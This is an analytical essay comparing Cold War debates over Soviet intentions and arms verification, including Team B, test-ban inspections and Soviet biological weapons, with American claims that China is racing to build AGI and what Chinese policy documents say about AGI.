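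Pipes's claim was about what Soviet leaders expected to happen if war came. When a critic wrongly said he had claimed that Moscow wanted a war, Pipes replied in a 1979 letter to the *New York Review of Books* that Soviet leaders hoped to reach their global objectives without fighting the United States.

### What Soviet officials said afterwards

In the early 1990s John Hines, a former American army officer who had spent years analysing Soviet forces for the government, interviewed more than 20 Soviet officers, weapons officials and military analysts. The resulting Pentagon-funded study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), compared their answers with what Americans had believed. Hines tried to ask everyone the same questions and to interview them alone, and he returned to the best-informed over several years. He could not check their accounts against Soviet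 defence archives because almost all the records from after 1963 remained closed.

The interviews support Team B on several points of doctrine. Former officials admitted that the Soviet Union had tried to gain nuclear superiority. One of them, the military analyst Vitalii Tsygichko, said the government officially adopted the idea of parity only after 1985. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) explains that Soviet strategists thought the nuclear balance was always shifting, so a country that stopped trying to get ahead would fall behind. Team B was also right that Soviet planners saw no conflict between deterring a war and preparing to fight one. They built weapons they could use if deterrence failed, and thought this made the threat credible.

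The CIA's forecasts had gone badly wrong in the way Team B described. In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have between 400 and 700 intercontinental missile launchers by the middle of 1970, but it had 1,371. The 1965 forecast was explicitly based on the assumption that Soviet leaders wanted "a satisfactory deterrent". Mirror-imaging is an odd name for this mistake, however, because, as Garthoff points out, the United States was itself deploying more than 1,000 such missiles when a few hundred would have been enough to deter an attack. The analysts assumed that Moscow shared the American theory of deterrence, but their forecast would have been much closer if they had assumed that it would build as many missiles as the United States did.

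Team B's most important claim, that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, holds up much worse. In 1968 a Soviet Defence Ministry study found that the country could not win such a war even if it struck first. At an exercise in 1972 the leadership heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of industry. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, trembled when asked to push a button and wanted to be told that it was only an exercise. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contrasts these findings with Pipes's claim that Moscow thought the better-prepared country could win and "emerge a viable society". Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who headed the General Staff from 1984 to 1988, told Hines and colleagues that neither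 side would win and that nuclear weapons were really political tools.

The official Soviet doctrine that Pipes quoted did allow for victory, and according to Hines, superiors suppressed several internal studies that suggested otherwise. An outsider who read Soviet military writing closely could reach Pipes's conclusion in good faith. The mistake was to treat doctrine as a record of what the leaders privately expected. Brezhnev had also said in public that nuclear war would be "unwinnable" and "madness", as *Time* recalled in *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. He seems to have meant it, but Americans had good reason to discount it as propaganda, since a government planning to win a war would have said the same thing.

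The interviews also suggest a different motive for seeking superiority. Nearly everyone Hines spoke to said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They cited its accurate missiles with several warheads each and its refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. They also pointed out that American missile silos were close together and, by Soviet standards, rather weakly protected. Soviet planners reasoned that missiles that could not survive an attack must be meant for use before one. This was mirror-imaging too, because they were judging American silos by how Soviet engineers would have built them.

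Soviet analysts also made worst-case estimates. Around 1971 the researcher Sergei Blagovolin worked on a study which concluded that American industry could, within a few months of mobilising, produce 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year. He told Hines and colleagues that officials used the estimate to justify Soviet arms programmes through the 1970s and 1980s. A later review in which he took part concluded that the Soviet Union's arms build-up had created its enemies and helped to ruin its economy.

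Much of the build-up had little to do with strategy. Under Brezhnev, the ministries that made weapons had more say over quantities than the armed forces that would use them, and at one point they were developing 12 intercontinental missiles. When some officials proposed cutting missile numbers, the industry's managers objected that people would lose their jobs. American analysts who inferred Soviet ambitions from the number of missiles were therefore partly measuring the wish to keep factories running. This is the most disputed of Hines's findings. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not persuaded that industry had that much influence over the size of Soviet forces.

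Team B also overestimated what the Soviet Union could build. It expected about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It criticised the CIA for predicting that the SS-16, a mobile missile, would remain a small programme, but the Soviet Union deployed none. While Team B was describing a relentless build-up, Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending, and they did not speed it up again for nine years. American intelligence had also found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and Team B treated this lack of evidence as ominous. It is hard to see what evidence could have reassured analysts who reasoned this way.

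Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms turned out to be wrong. That judgment is fair to Team B's weapons forecasts but too harsh on its account of Soviet doctrine. Garthoff had long argued that Soviet leaders accepted a stable balance and had given up on superiority, but the interviews contradict him. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* found some of Team B's criticisms valid, especially on technical questions, but faulted the exercise for drawing on "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion". As recently as 2025, the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* credited Team B with exposing habits that continue to distort American assessments of adversaries.

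The interviews also have weaknesses. The people Hines questioned had lost the Cold War, were recalling events up to 25 years old and had reason to present themselves as cautious. They also disagreed. Akhromeev said that striking first on warning of an attack had become technically possible only very recently, while Lieutenant General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for him, said that the General Staff would have wanted to do so if it saw NATO preparing a nuclear launch. Batenin added that by 1987 many on the General Staff thought they were ready for a deep conventional offensive across Europe, with medium-range nuclear missiles held back to deter NATO from using its own. He described the plan as a response to a NATO attack, but it resembles Team B's warning that Moscow wanted to neutralise American nuclear weapons so that it could exploit its advantage in conventional ones.

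American policy meanwhile moved towards Team B's view. A member of the panel told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that Jimmy Carter's administration first rejected its conclusions but reached very similar ones within a couple of years. Carter then approved a new targeting policy, Presidential Directive 59. Officials leaked its main points so that Soviet leaders would know American missiles were aimed at what those leaders were thought to value most: their own power, the Soviet state and control of Eastern Europe. The purpose was to strengthen deterrence, but Hines found that Soviet officials took the directive as a plan for a surprise attack to destroy their leadership. The Americans had acted on a partly mistaken view of Soviet beliefs, and Soviet officials then misread what they did.

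### The inspections each side wanted

In early 1963, long before Team B, the two governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and argued over how much checking would be enough. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that would have needed such visits.

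Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Seismology narrowed the choice, because instruments have known limits and false alarms have measurable rates, but it could not settle what risk was tolerable. One argument concerned muffling an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on the local rock, on whether engineers could dig the cavity unnoticed, and on what other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that all of this would go well for the cheat, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught.

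The choice between three and seven inspections could depend on how someone saw Soviet leaders. Suppose that instruments left 20 tremors a year unexplained, that one of them was a secret test and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would give a 15% chance of finding the test, and seven would give 35%. By the deterrence formula used earlier, three visits would be enough only if being caught would harm the Soviet Union at least 5.7 times as much as a hidden test would benefit it. For seven visits, the harm would need to be only 1.9 times the benefit. Someone who thought Soviet leaders had little to gain from secret testing could therefore accept three visits, while someone who thought they had a great deal to gain would want seven or more. Real inspectors would have better chances because they would go to the most suspicious sites first, but the choice between three and seven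 would still depend on the same judgement.

The question came up again with SALT II, the treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979. Carter's officials defended the treaty by arguing that verification needed to be adequate, not perfect. The treaty provided for no inspectors on Soviet soil, so monitoring depended on satellites and listening stations. Because of the Iranian revolution, the United States had just lost two stations that tracked Soviet missile tests. Critics also objected that Soviet engineers were encoding some of the data their missiles transmitted during tests.

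Team B's view of Soviet aims made such gaps look more dangerous. A few hidden missiles would be of little use to leaders who wanted only to deter an attack, but might greatly help leaders who thought they could win a war and saw arms talks as a form of competition. Team B had also accused the CIA of playing down the threat partly because the agency knew what was at stake in the arms talks. The CIA helped set American verification requirements and monitor Soviet compliance, so the charge probably also weakened confidence in its assurances about the treaty. The panel's conclusions had leaked to the press almost at once, in what the Senate Intelligence Committee called a "garbled and one-sided form".

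The evidence that Team B changed the verification debate is circumstantial and rests mostly on who was involved. Garthoff notes that some of the advisers who had pushed for the exercise were then helping to organise the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against the arms talks. Nitze became one of SALT II's best-known critics, but his main complaint was that its terms favoured Moscow, which better monitoring would not have fixed. The loss of the Iranian stations would have caused trouble for verification whatever anyone thought of Soviet intentions. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because Carter asked senators to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan's officials later spoke of "effective" instead of "adequate" verification and pressed for inspections on Soviet territory.

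### A renunciation that many Soviet scientists did not believe

The Soviet Union also misjudged American restraint. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States later destroyed its stockpile without Soviet inspectors present. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history.

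Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of the organisation that ran much of this work, moved to the United States in 1992. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and thought the Americans had hidden their programme better. He said he changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991.

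This is reasonably good evidence that disbelief was common among Soviet weapons scientists, but much weaker evidence that disbelief caused the expansion. Alibek joined the programme in 1975, after the leadership had decided to enlarge it, so he could report what his superiors told their staff but not what the Politburo had thought. Disbelief was also convenient for people who were breaking a treaty and wanted to think of their work as defence. It may also have had a basis, because Garthoff reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false information suggesting that the United States still had a secret biological programme. If he is right, some Soviet officials drew a reasonable conclusion from evidence that Americans had planted.

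Even without that deception, Moscow would have found the renunciation hard to check. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and may sit in a building that also holds valuable commercial secrets. The United States gave up weapons and closed laboratories, but a suspicious observer could suppose that the work had moved elsewhere.

The case suggests that a state should not expect its restraint to reassure a rival that cannot verify it, even when the restraint is genuine and requires sacrifice. Restraint can still make sense for other reasons. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so giving them up was reasonable whether or not Moscow believed the United States had done so.

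A rival may also fail to respond for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. Hines concluded that if the United States had cut back its nuclear modernisation, the Soviet Union would probably have kept building, both because it wanted to get ahead and because its factories needed the work. An American observer might have mistakenly attributed this to Soviet doubts about American restraint.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

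The Cold War dispute concerned weapons that people could count. By the mid-1960s American satellites gave fairly accurate totals of the Soviet missile launchers already in place, and analysts made their big errors in forecasting and in judging Soviet purposes. These counts made it possible to check Team B's predictions within about ten years. Analysts have no such count for AI, even when they know how many chips a country has, and a model can be copied without leaving anything for a satellite to see. Analysts who disagree about what Chinese leaders want may therefore also disagree about what China has, and each disagreement can make the other worse.

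In Daley's view, nuclear agreements had a further advantage because some depended partly on both sides accepting parity and their own vulnerability. If leaders think the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, they may have no comparable reason to stop. The Soviet interviews complicate this argument. Moscow signed arms agreements in 1972 and 1979 while still seeking superiority, so acceptance of parity cannot have been essential. Moscow's knowledge that it could not win a nuclear war may have mattered more. The closest equivalent in AI would be a belief that nobody can win the race, because a lead would not last or the winner might lose control of what it built.

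The Soviet state owned its missile factories, but its leaders did not fully control how many missiles those factories made. American and Chinese AI comes mostly from companies with customers, investors and plans of their own. Inferring what Chinese leaders believe from what Chinese laboratories build is therefore even less reliable than inferring Soviet strategy from Soviet missiles. But Chinese AI companies publish research, release models that foreigners can test and talk openly about their aims, while Soviet missile designers worked in secret. American analysts of China have much more to read than Team B did, though much of it concerns what companies want rather than what the government expects.

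## The American claim that China is racing to AGI

The best-known official call for an American race to AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. The USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, sent on 19 November 2024, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project its highest priority for supplies.

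The recommendation comes first in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter with much evidence about Chinese ambitions in AI. In May 2017 a Google program beat China's top Go player, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment". Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The commission cited an estimate that state-led investment in China's chip industry had passed $150 billion since 2014, and an official target to raise the country's computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. In a sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, 119 were for AI, and over half of those were for autonomous vehicles or for intelligence and reconnaissance.

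This is good evidence that Chinese leaders want to lead in AI. The commission said they wanted economic growth, independence from foreign suppliers and preparation for a possible war over Taiwan. But it offered no evidence that they were trying to build machines that outperform people at every task. It also reported that Chinese companies were at least a year behind American ones in generative AI and that censorship might hold their models back. The head of the Chinese technology company Baidu had complained that China was wasting computing power on too many models.

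One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, went further than the report's text, telling Reuters when it came out that "China is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). Helberg was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces, and later became an under secretary of state.

### What critics said was missing

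The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day with *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in his newsletter, Obsolete. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the commission's nearly 800-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He asked why, if Helberg had solid evidence that China was racing, the commission hadn't printed it, though he did not claim to know that China wasn't.

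Lovely also looked at China's 2017 plan, which set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030, or about $190 billion by his figure. One forecast put the 2030 market at $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States, so he thought the target showed an ordinary wish for industrial growth. This is weak evidence, because Chinese officials set the target five years before ChatGPT appeared and could have changed their minds since. His objection to the commission's definition of AGI is stronger. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all areas of thought, then added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of the definition and fail the second, so it is unclear what the United States would have to build to win.

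Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. In fact, the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. American intelligence made the opposite mistake in the 1960s and forecast far too few Soviet missiles. These errors are a reason to distrust confident estimates of a rival, whether high or low.

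Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, responded with a comment that Lovely added to his article. The comment relayed the impressions of Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had been meeting investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found no interest there in an AI arms race. People there expected China to copy any American breakthrough within a few years and sell it more cheaply. "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project," Gwern wrote. "There is no race." This testimony is second-hand and predates DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and Hsu's contacts may not have known what the top leadership was planning. It carries some weight because Hsu had usually talked up Chinese technology.

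Gwern also asked what the United States would do if it won. An American success would show Chinese leaders that AGI was possible, and they would start a crash programme. In the year or two before that programme succeeded, Washington could sabotage Chinese projects, bomb them, license the technology to China or simply enjoy the economic growth. Gwern doubted that supporters of a race had considered which they would choose. Gwern added that the leaders of the original Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they learned that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project.

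In February 2025 Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the AGI programme, told Axios (2025) that he had asked his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it had pulled ahead. Helberg had stated as fact that China was racing, but Kuiken was making a worst-case assumption that did not depend on knowing China's aims. His account also makes it less likely that the commission relied on secret evidence, because a commissioner who had seen proof of a Chinese AGI programme would have had little need to ask the others to assume one. The chapter's stated sources were a public hearing, conversations with experts and open publications.

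Some of the commission's critics accepted that America had to lead. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, called American leadership in AGI vital but preferred the Apollo moon programme as a model, because it had involved all of society.

Ngor Luong, a senior policy analyst at the commission, later described China differently. She wrote that it had a "fundamentally different theory of how AI leadership is won", in which the winner is the country that uses AI most widely and keeps improving it (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*). She left open whether Chinese leaders preferred this approach or had settled for it because they lacked chips. Luong still thought the contest would shape the balance of power for decades, so Americans who stop believing that China is racing to AGI need not become less worried about China.

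### From Silicon Valley to the White House

The claim is at least seven years older than the commission's report. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer retells it in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the claim. The article draws on a forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and three co-authors, including the article's author.

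The wider American alarm has been traced to China's 2017 AI plan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause the country to fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some policymakers in Washington came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays spread these ideas further. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implied that it had not yet done so.

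As the Biden administration left office in January 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described what senior Biden officials had said in private. Its reporters summarized many conversations by writing that every move was meant to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". Transformer treats this as evidence that American policy had settled on a race to AGI. But the reporters' phrase describes what American officials wanted to prevent, so it does not show that they thought China was trying to build AGI.

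Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Axios on the record that the next few years would decide whether China or America prevailed in an AI arms race, and that Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI. A year later he was less definite about China's part in the race. In a January 2026 essay, he and Tal Feldman treated it as uncertain whether China was racing to the frontier or prioritizing the spread of AI through its economy, according to a summary in Observatorio Global's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a PBS interview the next month, he described a headlong race by both countries as one scenario, and said that the heads of major American AI labs were among those who thought it was already happening. Sullivan had seen the best American intelligence until January 2025. If it had clearly shown that China was racing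 to AGI, he would have had less reason to call the question open, though secrecy rules might have stopped him from saying so.

Trump's officials kept the word "race" but often changed its meaning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. He defined the race as a contest to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications, as Axios reported in *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). This view gives officials a reason to sell chips abroad that they would have reason to withhold if they expected the race to end decisively.

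Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and one of the main people in charge of Trump's AI policy, has described the stakes more dramatically. In May 2026 he said that China was second in AI and "trailing substantially" (IANS, *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*). In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said at an event held by the news site Breitbart that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (ChinaTechNews.com 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). By November he was preparing for the Shenzhen summit and wanted the new dialogue on AI to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews.com 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

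Bessent's warnings about what would happen if China won show what he believes is at stake, but they contain little about what Chinese leaders expect from AI. He did offer one reading of their motives in May, when he said he did not think China would be discussing AI with the United States if it were leading, according to Lawder, in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He repeated the point in his June speech, and the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) quoted it in *美财长大放厥词* (2026), under a headline accusing him of ranting. He may be right, since the weaker side in a contest often has more to gain from talks. But an official who attributes China's interest in talks to weakness will not see it as evidence of restraint.

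### What the companies told Washington

AI companies have used the race to argue for a wide range of policies. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invoked it in every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would let China take the lead.

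Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out its view on 14 May 2026 in a paper called "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership". In the first scenario, the United States has a commanding lead. In the second, Chinese AI stays about level with American AI and authoritarian governments end up leading. Anthropic concluded that Washington should do more to keep restricted chips from Chinese laboratories. The argument does not depend on Chinese leaders believing in AGI, because the danger it describes is what they could do with powerful AI once they had it.

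Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, disputed seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. The two most important to the paper's argument were that transformative AI would arrive within about two years and that an army could field a new capability "in weeks, not years". Ding answered that people in AI policy had been telling him since 2017 that AGI was two years away. He had also studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, each of which had spread slowly. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than weapons.

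A third assumption was that if Chinese models matched American ones, China would put them to use faster than the United States would. Ding pointed out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He also thinks China is well behind the United States at getting military and civilian industry to share technology and staff. If he is right, a Chinese model as good as the best American one would give China less power than Anthropic fears.

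Ding's evidence about adoption is stronger than his joke about timelines. A forecast that slips by a year or two may still be roughly right, and many experts have moved their estimates earlier. AI might also be able to improve itself, which electricity could not. Ding accepts that this might speed things up, but his main reply is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software entirely with AI and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up its mistakes. That experiment shows the tools were awkward for one small team, and better tools could remove much of the work. Ding also concedes that Anthropic has a point about Chinese rules on software flaws, which might require a company to tell the government about flaws that a powerful hacking model had found.

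Lovely questioned whether China was trying to reach AGI first, while Ding questioned whether reaching it first would matter as much as Anthropic supposed. These are separate beliefs, so the United States could be wrong about one and right about the other.

### Why the claim spread

Transformer's history describes American policymakers as projecting their own hopes and fears about AGI onto China. It quotes Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, who said that Americans tell a heroic story in which one laboratory crosses a frontier and humanity enters a new era. He sees little of this in Chinese discussion. Kuiken made a small projection of this kind in his interview when he justified the AGI programme partly by saying that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which was certainly true of the leading American companies.

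If projection were the main cause, officials' views of China should depend more on their own theories of AI than on what they know about China, and should change when those theories do. The change from Biden to Trump fits this fairly well. Officials who expected AGI feared that China would get there first, while those who doubted it, such as Krishnan, described a fight over whose technology the world would use. However, Luong and other specialists also say China is doing something close to what Krishnan described, so Trump's officials may have projected their own theory onto China and been right by luck. A better test would compare officials who share a theory of AI but differ in how much they know about China. If the China specialists among them were much less likely to see a race to AGI, projection would be a good explanation for why the others see one.

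Commercial interest is easier to document. Palantir and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essays, and it now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. But companies appeal to the race in support of different policies. Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling to the world. This suggests that many officials already believed in the race and that lobbyists found it useful. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

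The charge of self-interest can also be unfair to people who believe what they say. Anthropic gains when its Chinese competitors lack chips, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for a slowdown, which a company interested only in sales would have little reason to want. Critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organisations that Transformer's history credits with shaping Biden's policy. That link would give Transformer a reason to go easy on those organisations, so it does little to discredit the history.

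Internal records would help show whether the Americans who made this claim believed it. If company executives and officials described China in private as they did in public, they probably believed what they said. Axios found that Biden's officials were even blunter in private, which is evidence that they were not just repeating a slogan. The official who dismissed Altman's 2017 warning as a sales pitch had presumably looked for the Chinese project and not found it. The timing of claims is also evidence, because a lobbyist would be expected to warn more often when a bill or a budget is at stake, whatever is happening in China.

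The third explanation is deliberate caution, which Kuiken stated openly. People who are only being cautious should say that China might be racing and want to find out whether it is. The commission did not fit this pattern well, since its technology chapter recommended an American AGI programme but no new effort to learn what Chinese laboratories were aiming for. A careful planner would also have asked how Beijing would react to a publicly declared race. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's AI plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

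The three explanations can all be true of the same person. An executive may project their own beliefs about AGI onto China, profit from the claim that China is racing, and sincerely think it prudent to plan for the worst.

### The case for planning on a race

Defenders of the claim can point out that waiting for proof may be dangerous. The Chinese government does not publish its most sensitive plans, and in 1964 it tested an atomic bomb developed through a secret national programme. A prudent government therefore plans for what a rival could do, and China has the engineers, electricity and industry to make a serious attempt at AGI.

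Beijing can also change its mind quickly. It issued its national AI plan two months after the defeat at Go, and a convincing demonstration of AGI would be a much bigger shock. American leaders might learn of a Chinese crash programme only after it had been running for some time.

How dangerous this would be depends on how fast China could turn a decision into computing power. Four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2025. An estimate for China's main cloud providers was under $40 billion, though another analyst put the Chinese total at $98 billion. The largest American model in Luong's comparison used about 33 times as much computing power in training as the largest Chinese one. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the United States would hold "the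 decisive advantage" if everything depended on compute and a race to AGI (Chan). Chinese leaders could find the money in weeks but would struggle to get the chips. They might catch up sooner by stealing an American model, but the best defence against theft is better security at American laboratories, which works whether or not China is racing.

The most direct evidence for the claim is that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all named AGI as their companies' goal, and the Chinese state can direct such companies when it wants to. Defenders of the claim can add that the American race also consists mostly of private companies with government encouragement. By that standard China may be racing too, though with less money. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But a company can want AGI for profit or prestige without its government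 believing that the first country to build it will dominate the rest.

This case justifies preparing for a Chinese race to AGI better than it justifies announcing that one has begun. Officials who are only being cautious have reason to want inspections, which would show them more of what China is doing, but those who are certain that China is racing may not be reassured by anything inspectors report.

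## What Chinese policy and laboratories show about belief in AGI

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), has appeared in national policy since 2017. *Tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so an official who uses the phrase may mean a machine that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or just a chatbot that can do several jobs. To learn what Chinese leaders believe, an analyst has to work out which meaning they intend, and then whether their spending matches it.

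The phrase began as a translation of "AGI". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that the researcher Pei Wang proposed it for the idea his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising under that name in the early 2000s. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They conclude that both countries mean the same endgame.

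But some people use *tongyong rengong zhineng* more loosely than whoever coined the term. A survey of the industry under that name by CCID, a state research institute, illustrated the industry's growth with the market for large language models, which companies already sell (中国电子信息产业发展研究院, 2025). Zhu Songchun uses the term for something far more ambitious. He returned from the United States in 2020 to found a state-backed institute in Beijing that tries to build machines with human cognitive abilities. In 2024 his team unveiled Tong Tong, a virtual little girl that it called the world's first general intelligent agent, and the city's government mentioned her in its annual report, according to *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), a booklet on the institute's work. Superintelligence has a different Chinese name, and *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a dialogue in the *People's Daily*, treated it as a separate subject.

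### The term in national policy, 2017 to 2026

China's 2017 AI plan mentions AGI once, in passing, in a phrase about research on mathematical models and theory, as the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan noted in his newsletter, High Capacity, in February 2026. The plan set targets for other things, such as the size of the AI industry. Its main goal, in DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), is for China to become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The translators later gave differing views of the plan in DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*. One saw it as a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", and another saw it as a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters. Experts from across the government helped to draft the plan, so the single mention shows that at least one of them thought AGI worth researching, but not that the leadership expected anyone to achieve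 it.

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, the small group of officials at the top of the Communist Party, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, discussed the meeting in an early 2025 debate between two invented characters, a Believer who thinks China is racing to AGI and a Skeptic who doesn't. The Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so the leaders must have discussed human-level machines. The Skeptic answers that party media usually explain a new phrase after the leaders have used it. A couple of months after the meeting, an article in the *People's Daily* cited it and contrasted *tongyong* AI, which can do many tasks, with specialised AI. The article described *tongyong* AI as being in its "early stages", which suggests the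 term referred to something that already existed.

The article is good evidence of what the party wanted officials to understand, but not of what the leaders said in private. The industry ministry seems to have taken the term to mean something modest. It listed the term as a focus of a new funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described were to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, by which time American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

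Local governments adopted the phrase too. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures for exploring new paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan, and more than 300 teams entered a national competition there, some hoping for provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, sees these programmes as trials for a national AGI policy (Johnson 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*). The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate notes that the local plans concentrate on uses such as healthcare, government services and self-driving cars. Official funding also gives companies and universities a reason to describe whatever they are doing as *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

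The clearest official use of *tongyong rengong zhineng* came in March 2026, in the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. One sentence encourages work on AI that handles text, images and sound, on agents (AI that carries out tasks by itself), on robots and on swarms, and says China will explore paths for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The next sentence promotes "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) and models for particular industries. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) argues that because the plan lists the two separately, readers can no longer safely assume the term means general-purpose AI. The wording supports this reading, since officials would be unlikely to ask researchers to look for a path to something that companies already sell and that the next sentence promotes.

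Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, still translates the term as "general-purpose AI" in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. She notes that American definitions of AGI usually emphasise human-like intelligence, while the Chinese phrase describes how widely a tool can be used. But she thinks the talk of "pathways" points to a goal some years away. She and Qian therefore agree that the government means something that doesn't exist yet. A government can explore a path to such a machine without expecting it soon, thinking it would be decisive or worrying about losing control of it.

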